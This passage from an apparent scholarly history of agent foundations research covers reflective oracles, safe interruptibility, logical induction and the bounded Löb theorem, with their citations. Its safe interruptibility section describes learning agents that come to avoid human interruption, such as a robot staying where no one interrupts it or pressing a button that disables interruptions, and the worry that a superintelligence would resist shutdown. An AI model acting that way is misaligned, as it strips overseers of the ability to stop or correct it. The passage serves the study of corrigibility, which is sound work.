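No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues proved that a computer can approximate one. Their algorithm assigns answers to the first k queries, with precision that improves as k grows, and checks in finite time whether those answers obey the rules so far. It then extends the list, backtracking whenever no extension works. The answers eventually converge, though nobody can tell at any given moment how close they are to their final values. The proof that the search never gets stuck permanently depends on the 2015 existence theorem. They called their solution "purely theoretical" but suggested that practical methods might come from it.

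Kalai and Lehrer's theorem also assumes that the players know the game. Leike and colleagues gave an example of what can go wrong when they do not. Two agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other, who wins when the choices differ, always plays heads. The second agent could win more often by playing tails in most rounds, but its prior gives a very high probability to receiving zero reward forever if it ever departs from its habit, so it never tries tails. The agent that wins on a match keeps to its habit for the same reason. Each responds sensibly to its own beliefs, but they never reach an equilibrium.

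Their remedy was Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes the agent explore. If every agent does this, the probability that each is playing close to a best response tends to 1. The conference paper only summarises these multi-agent results, and the proofs are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

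MIRI announced that the paper resolved "a longstanding open problem in game theory". Nine years later, two of its three authors qualified that claim in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025). The 2025 paper credits the 2016 paper with the first solution to the problem, but adds that the earlier authors "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to the version that Kalai and Lehrer had posed. The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games, for which it needed Thompson sampling, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players choose the best response to their beliefs. The 2025 paper proves convergence for those players in a known repeated game, and rebuilds the oracles to handle more than two possible outputs.

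### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong started with the example of a warehouse robot that can stay indoors and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. The rewards correctly reflect the designers' view that carrying is more important. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns nothing. Because of these interruptions, a robot that learns from experience may learn to stay indoors. Deleting the interrupted episodes from its experience does not reliably help, because this can introduce another bias.

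Their solution was to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour rather than an event in its surroundings. An interruption scheme has three parts. A signal I indicates when to interrupt, for example when an operator presses a button. An interruption policy determines the robot's actions during the interruption, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff. A number θ between 0 and 1 limits how often the signal takes effect. At each step the robot follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I, and its own policy otherwise.

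The limit is necessary because if people always interrupted an agent in some situation, it could never learn what would happen there without interruption. So θ starts below 1 and rises towards 1 as the agent learns.

An agent's own policy is safely interruptible if, for any signal and any interruption policy, there is some schedule of θ rising to 1 under which the agent's own policy becomes optimal for the original task, even though the agent learns from experience that includes the interruptions. Informally, the agent should come to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. The strong version of the definition requires the shortfall from optimal behaviour to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the average shortfall over time.

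An example with two rooms shows why this is not automatic. Each reward counts half as much as one received a step earlier. In room 1, action b earns 0.9 and leaves the robot where it is, while action a earns 1 and takes it to room 2. In room 2, action a earns 1 again, but an overseer may force the robot to take action b, which earns nothing.

| Plan | Value with no interruptions | Value if interruptions in room 2 occur at least half the time |
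|---|---|---|
| Always a | 2 | below 1.75 |
| Always b in room 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

A robot that treats interruptions as part of its task will choose b and stay in room 1, where nobody interrupts it, although it should choose a for the task its designers set.

Whether a learning algorithm makes this mistake depends on one term in its formula. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run value of taking action a in situation s. After each step they nudge the estimate towards a target. For Q-learning the target is

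r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′,

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is the discount on future rewards. For Sarsa the target is

r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

In the two-room example, Q-learning values room 2 by the best action available there, even though the overseer sometimes forces a worse one. It values a in room 1 at 2 and b at 1.9 (0.9 now, plus half of 2), so it correctly prefers a. Sarsa includes the forced action in its target, so it gives room 2 a lower value and learns to prefer b. Researchers call Q-learning "off-policy" because it can learn the value of one way of behaving while following another, and Sarsa "on-policy" because it learns the value of the behavior it is following.

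Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in any task with a finite number of situations where the agent can get from any situation to any other. Q-learning reaches the best policy as long as the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, and they gave schedules under which θ rises to 1 slowly enough for that to remain true. Sarsa needs a small change to be safely interruptible. When the overseer interrupts, the update should use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

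The last part of the paper responds to some writers' worry that a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off because shutdown would reduce its expected reward. As a counterexample, Orseau and Armstrong took an idealised agent, which no computer can run, that learns to behave optimally in every deterministic environment a program could generate. They modified it slightly and proved that the modified agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense. This shows that very capable agents need not resist interruption, though not that they usually won't. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly without estimating values, could be made safely interruptible as easily. They also thought that scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, might need a completely different solution, because the agent ought to prepare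 for them.

Armstrong had also co-written the 2015 paper on corrigibility. Yudkowsky (2017) called the UAI paper "groundbreaking" in a wiki entry, *Interruptibility*, and classed the new problem as a part of corrigibility viewed from a machine learning perspective.

### Who took up the two papers

No dated citation count for either paper has turned up in any database. The nearest figure covers all of one author's work. Rankless' profile *Laurent Orseau*, which uses OpenAlex data, listed 265 citations for 17 papers in a copy from 2 September 2025. That total counts only citations from papers that have themselves been cited, and it is little help in estimating the count for any one paper. It is therefore unclear which of the two UAI papers has more citations. The works that cite them differ in how they use the results.

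El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, restated the definition of interruptibility and extended it to several agents that learn at the same time. This is harder because interrupting one agent also changes what the others experience. They worked at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, and presented the paper at NeurIPS, so it is an outside citation that extends the result. A Cambridge reading group, Engineering Safe AI, later set their paper as reading and listed Orseau and Armstrong's beside it, in a talks.cam notice with the same title as the 2017 paper, a kind of use that no citation database records.

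*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposed a different solution to the same problem, "virtualization", which adapts existing techniques for attacking machine learning systems. It is slightly inaccurate in describing Orseau and Armstrong's method as a modification of Q-learning that adds a parameter, θ, to the Q-learning equation. They proved that Q-learning needs no modification, and θ belongs to the interruption scheme. A database would count this citation without indicating that the summary was inaccurate.

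*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the idea into a test. The agent moves around a small grid towards a goal, and on one square it has a 50% chance of being interrupted. A button elsewhere disables the interruptions. An ordinary agent can earn the most reward by going to the button first, but a safely interruptible one should ignore it. The test only approximates the definition, and it can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming. According to dblp, Orseau is one of the paper's eight authors, so this is a self-citation. The first author is Leike, who had written the grain of truth paper a year earlier.

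The interruptibility paper is still known. *Corrigibility and Interruptibility* (2026), a blog post, calls it the first rigorous formal treatment of the problem, but wrongly says it appeared at NIPS, the conference now called NeurIPS. One blog post is weak evidence about recent scholarship, and researchers may well have cited the paper in 2025 and 2026 in works outside this small sample.

The known uses of reflective oracles and the grain of truth result come later and are more technical. An early forum post, *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes Savage*, called the work of Leike and colleagues the most serious attack on the problem so far. The post also criticised the work because Thompson sampling "sacrifices many horizons" before play converges, meaning that the agents spend long periods exploring at the expense of reward.

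Wyeth and colleagues' 2025 paper is a self-citation, because Leike and Taylor are among its authors, and it both corrects and extends the earlier work. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles to model agents that predict their own future actions as well as their surroundings. Such an agent faces a grain of truth problem about itself, because its own policy has to be among the policies it considers possible. The paper uses the oracles to meet this condition and adds a variant called the "reflective universal inductor". It credits the framework to Fallenstein and colleagues.

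*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (November 2026) returned to a project that Fallenstein and colleagues had left for future work in 2015. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that might have generated the data, and a version with a reflective oracle could include programs that consult the oracle. The paper cites the 2015 and 2016 papers, the main paper on logical induction, a preprint by Kosoy and the 2025 successor. Given these references, the author seems close to agent foundations, and counting the paper as an outside citation would require evidence from the author's employment and funding.

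The 2026 paper cites the long 2015 preprint instead of the LORI abridgement, and the preprint of the grain of truth paper instead of the version in the conference proceedings. A database that counts only citations to the published versions could therefore miss both.

### Why their readers differed

In this sample, people outside the programme took up the interruptibility paper within a year and built tests and extensions on it. The grain of truth paper was cited by its own authors and, much later, by a few theorists of idealised agents. Four explanations seem possible, some better supported than others.

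Both papers have a link to reinforcement learning, so that cannot be the whole explanation. Leike and colleagues included a short dictionary that translates reinforcement learning terms into game theory. But Orseau and Armstrong's results were easier to put into practice, because they applied to Q-learning and Sarsa, textbook algorithms that many people already used. They showed which of the two was safe to interrupt and how to repair the other by changing one term. The grain of truth paper described an agent that depends on a device no computer can run exactly.

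The difficulty of the mathematics is closely connected with this, and the interruptibility paper offers a useful check because it contains both kinds of result. Its final theorem, about the idealised agent, needs much the same background as the grain of truth paper. The 2017 papers took up its definition and its analysis of Q-learning and Sarsa. Both parts had the same authors, conference and publicity, so these cannot explain why readers used one part more than the other. However, the idealised agent is both harder to understand and impossible to run, and a handful of papers cannot separate the two reasons.

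Orseau's position at Google DeepMind probably helped, but it is a weaker explanation. It may account for *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which he co-wrote, but not for the work at EPFL. The two groups of authors were also connected. Leike and Orseau had written another paper for the same conference, with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, which proved the property of Thompson sampling that the grain of truth paper relies on. By 2025 the grain of truth work also had authors at major laboratories, with Hutter at Google DeepMind and Leike at Anthropic.

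Press coverage is hard to separate from the DeepMind connection, because the company's name was part of the story. *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, by Pickles, is a University of Oxford news item about the interruptibility paper. El Mhamdi and colleagues recalled that many newspapers had described the work as Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. They thought this misleading, since building a kill switch is easy and the hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid it. The coverage may have brought the problem to their attention, but they needed the formal definition to extend the result. Press coverage seems a better explanation for passing mentions, such as the blog post with the wrong venue.

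Research institutes publicised the two papers more evenly. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016), an Oxford research centre where Armstrong worked, posted a notice about the interruptibility paper that emphasised the collaboration with DeepMind. It also announced the grain of truth paper, in nearly the same words as MIRI. If such announcements were enough to attract outside readers, they should have done so for both papers.

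The two papers also shared a venue that did not suit them equally. UAI's participants study AI, so they are the natural audience for a result about learning algorithms. The grain of truth problem came from economics. Kalai and Lehrer published their theorem in *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, and Nachbar published his impossibility results there too. None of the later works in the sample is an economics paper. Wyeth and colleagues seem to have had economists in mind when they wrote in 2025 that they use computability theory "only as a conceptual tool to solve a classic game theory problem". An economist working on that problem would have had little reason to look for its solution in the proceedings of an AI conference.

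## Logical induction: a long preprint and a short conference paper

The players in the grain of truth paper depend on an oracle that no computer can run exactly. In September 2016, five MIRI researchers released an algorithm that a computer can run, at least in principle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes how the algorithm assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises those probabilities as it learns more theorems.

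### The problem of logical omniscience

Logical uncertainty, one of the problems in the 2014 agenda, is uncertainty about questions that a person could answer by thinking for long enough, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Finding out how a coin landed, by contrast, requires looking at it.

Ordinary probability theory deals only with doubts like the one about the coin. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, because in logic any statement implies a true one. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of B. If B is false, they must be certain that it is false, by the same reasoning. A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore already know the digit, along with every other consequence of the axioms. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised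 this problem, called logical omniscience, by 1950.

The usual argument for the laws of probability has the same weakness. Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937) argued that people should obey the laws because anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But as the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against someone by knowing just one logical fact that the other person doesn't. Eells and Ian Hacking had both called for a weaker requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues supplied one by limiting how much computing the bookmaker can do.

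### Sentences as shares

Their framework is a market that opens once a day. Each sentence of the language has a share, worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner posts a price for every share as its probability that the sentence is true, so 75 cents for Goldbach's conjecture means 75% confidence. Meanwhile, a slow, reliable process publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might release every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

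Traders are programs that bet against the reasoner, which must buy or sell at the posted prices. A trader must choose its orders for day n in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵. This limit is a convenient choice, and a stricter one would produce a reasoner that runs faster but detects fewer patterns.

A trader's orders must also change smoothly with the price, because of sentences such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". This sentence is true and worth $1 at any price below 50 cents, so a trader should buy, but it is false and worthless at 50 cents or more, so a trader should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would satisfy them. If a trader's orders change smoothly, there is some price at which it neither buys nor sells. A reflective oracle avoids a similar problem by answering randomly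 at the threshold.

A trader's success depends on what its shares might be worth. On day n there are many ways to label the sentences true or false that agree with the theorems published so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each labelling W gives the trader a plausible net worth, which is the value of its shares minus the money it has spent. If T₁, T₂ and so on are its daily trades, the full collection of these values is

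{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W agrees with the theorems published by day n }.

A trader exploits the market if this collection has a lower limit but no upper limit, so the trader can gain without end while risking only a fixed amount. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits them, and a reasoner with such prices is called a logical inductor.

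Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the theorem appears on day 5.

| Day | Shares held | Money spent | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 4 | 4 | $2.00 | −$2.00 | $2.00 |
| 5 | 5 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 100 | 100 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |

The trader never risks more than $2 and its gains are unbounded, so these prices fail the criterion. The reasoner could stop this particular trader by raising the price to $1 once the theorem is proved.

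Escaping is harder when there is an endless supply of new theorems. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists, and each successive input takes far longer to run. Sentence n states that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. It is quick to write down, but proving it means running the program. Suppose also that on infinitely many days n, sentence n costs 90 cents or less. A trader can buy one such share, wait for the theorem to be proved, collect $1 and then buy the next cheap one. It never has more than 90 cents at stake, and it makes at least 10 cents each time, forever.

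A logical inductor must therefore price sentence n close to $1 by day n, once n is large enough, even if the sentence's proof will not appear for thousands of days. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction. They compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

Traders can even profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B alone. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once "A or B" is proved, at least one of them must be true, so the shares are worth at least $10. A reasoner who kept offering those prices would lose without limit, so the prices of undecided sentences have to be consistent with the logical relationships between them.

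The proof must also show that such prices exist and that a computer can find them. For any single trader, a fixed-point argument gives prices at which that trader makes no trades. The algorithm combines the polynomial-time traders into one "supertrader", which takes more of them into account each day. The algorithm then posts prices at which the supertrader makes no trades. If any one trader could exploit the market, the supertrader could too. The supertrader does not itself run in polynomial time, but a computer can still simulate it.

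### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues derive a long list of properties from this one condition, usually by describing a trader that would get rich if the property failed. The most important are these:

- The price of every sentence settles down to a limit. If a price went up and down forever, a trader could buy low and sell high.
- The limits obey the laws of probability. Every theorem ends at 1 and every sentence that the axioms refute ends at 0.
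- If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents.
- A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute keeps a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1.
- If some efficient method lists programs that all eventually stop, the reasoner learns to expect them to stop, often long before it could run them. For programs that never stop, it learns not to expect them to stop within any time that a computer can calculate in advance.
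- The reasoner comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current prices. For the sentence about its own price being below 50 cents, the price approaches 50 cents.
- The reasoner trusts its future prices, in the sense that it does not expect them to be wrong in any particular direction.

The last property is closest to the 2014 agenda's problem of how an agent can trust its successors. Gödel's theorem rules out full trust based on proof, but a logical inductor has a weaker, probabilistic kind. If it learns that its later self will give a sentence a probability above p, it should give the sentence at least about p now. This holds only if it knows the later probability to limited precision, because exact knowledge would let it predict self-referring sentences better than its later self.

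Garrabrant and colleagues gathered from earlier literature seventeen requirements for good reasoning about logical facts, and their algorithm meets twelve of them. They designed it to meet only two, that a computer can carry it out and that efficient traders cannot exploit it, and proved that the other ten follow. This is their main evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is, since a similar argument is part of why people accept the laws of probability.

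One unmet requirement, proposed by the logician Haim Gaifman in 1964, is that a reasoner who sees more and more examples of a general law should approach certainty about the law. No computable method can meet this requirement and also be consistent in the limit. The algorithm also uses its resources inefficiently and has no way to select which questions are worth working on. Most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

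### From preprint to conference

Garrabrant and colleagues posted the preprint to arXiv in September 2016 and last revised it there in December 2020. The Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an online archive of reports in theoretical computer science, also issued it as a report on 21 September 2016. MIRI's website offered both the full paper and an abridged version.

A refereed version followed within a year. In August, MIRI (2017) reported that the team had presented the work at the sixteenth Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK). *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) adapted it for that audience. The title's "non-omniscience" is closer than "logical uncertainty" to the vocabulary of epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. The paper also compares the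 approach with epistemic logicians' models of how limited reasoners change their beliefs.

The conference paper gives the criterion, the main theorems and a few sketches of arguments, but no full proofs. Everything else, including the algorithm, is in the preprint. The LORI paper on reflective oracles relied on its preprint in the same way. Referees at TARK judged the problem, the definitions and the interest of the results, but they would have had to read the preprint to check the proofs.

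The full 2016 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues does not seem to have appeared in a journal. A July 2025 copy of its dblp entry lists only the arXiv version, and MIRI's page for the work still called it a preprint in November 2025. Advisers to the foundation Open Philanthropy assessed the result early on to inform its grants, but their assessment does not replace a journal's review of the proofs.

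The preprint's length may have been an obstacle to journal publication. It has about 130 pages, and the construction and proofs take up roughly half of them, so a referee would have needed a great deal of time. Andrew Critch, one of the five authors, published a much shorter paper on bounded proofs in a logic journal in the same years, so the team was not avoiding journals altogether. None of this shows that the result is wrong. Many people have read the preprint, and several explained its argument in public within weeks.

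### The citation record

No database has yielded a dated citation count for either the preprint or the TARK paper. One aggregator site showed 35 citations in a copy from May 2026, but it is unclear which database that number came from and whether it covers one version or several. A database may well have separate records for the arXiv preprint, the report and the conference paper, and split the citations among them.

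The MaRDI portal, a catalogue of mathematical research data, lists the TARK paper as *A formal approach to the problem of logical non-omniscience*, with an identifier from zbMATH, the index of mathematical literature. The page repeats the phrase "0 references", which a reader could mistake for a citation count. The phrase means that individual entries in the catalogue have no source attached. The page also dates the paper to 2021, but the conference took place in 2017.

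The few confirmed citations come from AI safety or theoretical work close to it. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, whose author seems close to the programme, cites the preprint alongside the oracle papers. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) treats logical induction as related work. It studies how to estimate a mathematical quantity from arguments that fall short of proof. The guiding principle is to treat two expressions as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Such an estimator works deductively from the particular arguments it has received, whereas a logical inductor works inductively, giving more weight to methods that have predicted well so far.

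That citation is a background mention that draws a contrast, and it is doubtful whether it counts as an outside citation. The 2024 paper builds on 2022 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Christiano had written a MIRI technical report on the same problem in 2014, and Garrabrant and colleagues thanked him in the TARK paper for his comments.

*Math for AI safety* (September 2026), an invitation to mathematicians, mentions logical induction while discussing programs that cooperate with each other only if they can prove something about the other within a fixed budget. Such a program either finds the proof in time or does not. Logical induction can assign intermediate degrees of belief to statements that the program has neither proved nor disproved. The passage describes it as one answer to the problem and explains prices and shares for newcomers, so this is also a background mention. It suggests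 that ten years after the preprint, people introducing mathematicians to the subject still thought the result worth explaining.

Two other papers work on the same problem, but that alone does not make them citations. One is *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), which Oesterheld, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote with two co-authors. It appeared in the TARK proceedings six years after the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues. Because it is refereed and its title suggests it is close to the 2016 result, it is a natural place to look for an extension of the theorem.

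The other is a very traditional project by the standards of philosophers and logicians. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, ask whether an inductive logic, a system that assigns probabilities to sentences, can cover arithmetic and have probabilities that a computer can calculate. They show that several natural proposals give probabilities that no formula of arithmetic can even define. Their most natural weaker version gives probabilities that a formula can define but no computer can calculate.

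The limiting prices of a logical inductor can be defined in arithmetic but not computed. A computer can calculate the prices for any given day, which is enough to define their limit. But a program that could calculate the limit could also separate the theorems of arithmetic from the sentences that the axioms refute, and logicians have long known that no program can do this. The 2016 algorithm avoids the conflict because its prices are computable at each stage and become fully consistent only in the limit.

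No confirmed citation comes from a philosophy or logic journal, and none of the citing works is known to use the theorem in its own proofs. The sample is too small to show that no work has done so. Still, the absence of philosophers is surprising, because the paper addresses a problem they had written about since 1950 and discusses their work at length.

### Mathematicians' blogs

Mathematicians responded quickly on blogs. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, posted on 19 September 2016, Yuan (2016) introduced the paper to readers of the n-Category Café, a group blog on mathematics, physics and philosophy. He explained why the standard approach is too strong, using Gaifman's theorem that consistent probabilities for sentences amount to a probability distribution over all the structures that satisfy the axioms. Such a distribution can express doubt about which of those structures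 is the "true" system of numbers, but not about a digit of π, which is the same in all of them. Yuan hoped that the mathematical community would give the work more attention.

The post drew 25 comments. One reader asked how the algorithm works, and another, Oscar Cunningham, explained the supertrader and the fixed-point argument. The philosopher David Corfield asked whether the theory applied to the reasons mathematicians give for believing a conjecture, especially analogies. For example, after William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces, experts came to believe the Poincaré conjecture because it fitted into a broader conjecture that had separate evidence.

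Corfield also used a calculation to show how learning a logical fact can raise someone's confidence. Suppose you are 50% sure of your formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its top cut off. A friend points out that when the height is zero, your formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. You already knew the area of a ring, but you hadn't noticed that your formula agreed with it. A correct formula must agree, and suppose you put the probability that yours is wrong and agrees anyway at 10%. Your confidence should then rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. A reasoner who knew all logical consequences from the start could never gain confidence this way, because they would already know that the formula agreed.

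Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that a logical inductor does detect one kind of analogy. If an efficient method can write out two lists of hard sentences whose truth values usually match, the prices on one list will come to reflect the prices on the other. The mathematician Mike Shulman found this interesting "at least philosophically" but doubted that many real analogies could be written out as matching lists. Benson-Tilsen agreed. He added that if mathematicians' creative leaps follow some repeatable procedure, presumably a polynomial-time trader could use it too, and the prices would have to be at least as accurate. But this shows only that the reasoner would eventually do as well as the mathematicians. It doesn't explain how they recognise a good analogy, which was Corfield's question.

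In October 2016, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recommended the paper in a blog post, *Stuff That's Happened* (Aaronson 2016). He called it "sophisticated" and hoped that mathematicians, logicians, economists and others would read it. He had some connection to the work, as Garrabrant and colleagues thanked him for comments and said one of his essays partly inspired the limit on the traders' computing time.

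The sharpest objection came from the physicist Matt Leifer, who argued in the comments on Aaronson's post that logical omniscience is a false problem. On his reading of the Dutch book argument, rational people need only refuse bets they believe are certain to lose. Someone who doesn't know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can therefore bet on it without being irrational, and no new theory is needed. Leifer accepted that this weakens probability theory, because the rule that the probabilities of two exclusive events add up would apply only if the person believes the events are exclusive. He gave the example of betting on whether the next car will be red or green, then seeing a red car with green racing stripes.

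Another commenter replied that people who want to prove things about AI systems need probabilities for sentences in a formal language, where the problem is harder to avoid. Leifer's view defends the mathematician who bets on an open conjecture, but it places hardly any limit on the odds a person may choose. By that view, someone who gave even odds on every new case of a well-established pattern forever would be doing nothing wrong. The logical induction criterion rules that out, so anyone who thinks such a person is making a mistake has a reason to want something like it.

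AI safety researchers also continued to discuss logical induction. The Cambridge group that read the interruptibility papers held a session on the theorem in February 2018. Garriga Alonso's notice for it, *Logical Induction* (2018), lists the construction and its implications for aligning AI with human values as topics. Logical induction has its own tag on LessWrong, a forum where many agent foundations researchers post. Posts under the tag include introductions for beginners and "Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory", on the problem of turning a method for forming beliefs into one for making choices.

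## The bounded Löb theorem in the Journal of Symbolic Logic

Andrew Critch's article in the Journal of Symbolic Logic, like the work on logical induction, is about reasoners with limited resources. In Critch's article, these are programs that search for proofs about one another and must stop once the proofs get too long.

### Löb's theorem

A formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can express statements about its own proofs, because logicians can code any string of symbols as a number. Write ⊢ P for "the system proves P", and □P for the sentence within the system which states that P has a proof. One might expect the system to prove □P → P ("if P has a proof, then P is true") for every sentence P. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955, in the same journal, that it does so only for sentences it can already prove:

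if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

Let P be the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If Peano arithmetic could prove that the hypothesis is true provided it has a proof, then Peano arithmetic could prove the hypothesis itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where P is a contradiction. □P → P then amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

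Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Such a sentence automatically meets Löb's condition, so it is provable and true. MIRI's researchers saw that two programs could be in a similar position if each would cooperate given a proof that the other will.

### Programs that read each other's code

These are typical payoffs for a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with Ana's first:

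| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Ana defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, which earns them 0 each. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz changed the game by having the players submit programs that read each other's source code before acting. One such program cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. If Ana and Ben both submit it, they each earn 2, and neither gains by submitting something else, because the other's program would then defect. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. The cooperation is fragile because renaming a variable in one program is enough to end it.

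In 2014 Patrick LaVictoire, Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky designed programs that search for a proof instead of comparing code. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. By Löb's theorem, two FairBots cooperate even if their code differs. The six wrote two papers about this, which list their names in different orders. "Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem" appeared at a workshop on multi-agent interaction at that year's AAAI conference. "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" was a preprint, and papers from 2026 still cite it as one.

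The FairBot of 2014 considers proofs of every length, so no computer can run it. Its search never ends if the proof it is searching for does not exist. According to MIRI's *New paper on bounded Löb and robust cooperation of bounded agents*, some readers objected to these infinite methods and worried that the results might not carry over to finite computations.

It was not obvious that programs with limited proof searches would also cooperate. A real program has to stop after proofs of, say, k characters, and the steps in Löb's argument make proofs longer, so the proof that two programs need might always exceed their limit. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalled that several people had told him they expected limited programs to cooperate. He had never seen a satisfactory proof, and he was suspicious because "sometimes, things are hard to write up because they're false".

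### The theorem for proofs of limited length

Write □[n] P for the sentence which states that P has a proof of at most n characters. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be an increasing function that a computer can calculate. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give the theorem in this form. If there is a number k₁ such that

⊢ for all k > k₁, □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k),

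then there is a number k₂ such that

⊢ for all k > k₂, p(k).

The theorem also requires f(k) to exceed a fixed multiple of log k for all sufficiently large k. Some such condition is unavoidable because a proof about k has to mention k, which takes about log k digits to write. A multiple of log k is enough if the system can verify a proof of n characters with another proof whose length is proportional to n. The journal's theorem includes this version as a special case and also covers systems that need longer proofs for verification, where f may have to grow faster.

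Critch called the theorem "parametric" because k appears both in the limit on proof length and in the statement p(k). The logician Pavel Pudlák had already studied how long a system's proof must be to show that the system has no short proof of a contradiction. Critch wrote that he could probably have cited Pudlák for a fairly quick proof, except that statements about these programs often mention the length limit. Apart from learning the basics of the field, most of his work went into getting around this problem.

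### Two FairBots with a limit

Let FairBot(k) be a program that checks every string of up to k characters, cooperates if one of them is a valid proof that its opponent will cooperate with FairBot(k), and defects otherwise. Suppose Ana and Ben both submit FairBot(k), and let p(k) be the statement "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)".

1. Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most k characters. FairBot(k) checks every string of that length, so it finds the proof and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. The system can follow this reasoning for every k, so it proves that for all k, □[k] p(k) → p(k).
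2. Here f(k) is k itself, which grows much faster than log k. By the theorem there is a number k₂ such that the system proves p(k) for all k above k₂.
3. That proof has some fixed length. To apply it to one particular k takes a few more lines, whose length grows only like log k. When k is large enough, the whole proof fits within k characters, both programs find it, and Ana and Ben earn 2 each.

Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members whether the agents would cooperate, and after five minutes of discussion about 95% predicted defection. The usual reasoning is that each agent must prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on, which no finite proof could contain. Löb's method avoids this regress with a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." Anyone who verifies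 the sentence can conclude that the agents will cooperate. Since the agents do cooperate once they have verified that they will, the sentence is true, and this argument can be written out as a verification of it.

No program can exploit FairBot(k), because it cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the opponent does cooperate, so FairBot(k) never earns −1, however small k is. Against a program that always defects, no such proof exists, so FairBot(k) defects and both players get 0. If Ben replaces his FairBot with a program that defects against Ana's, he gets 0 instead of 2, which makes a pair of FairBots a program equilibrium.

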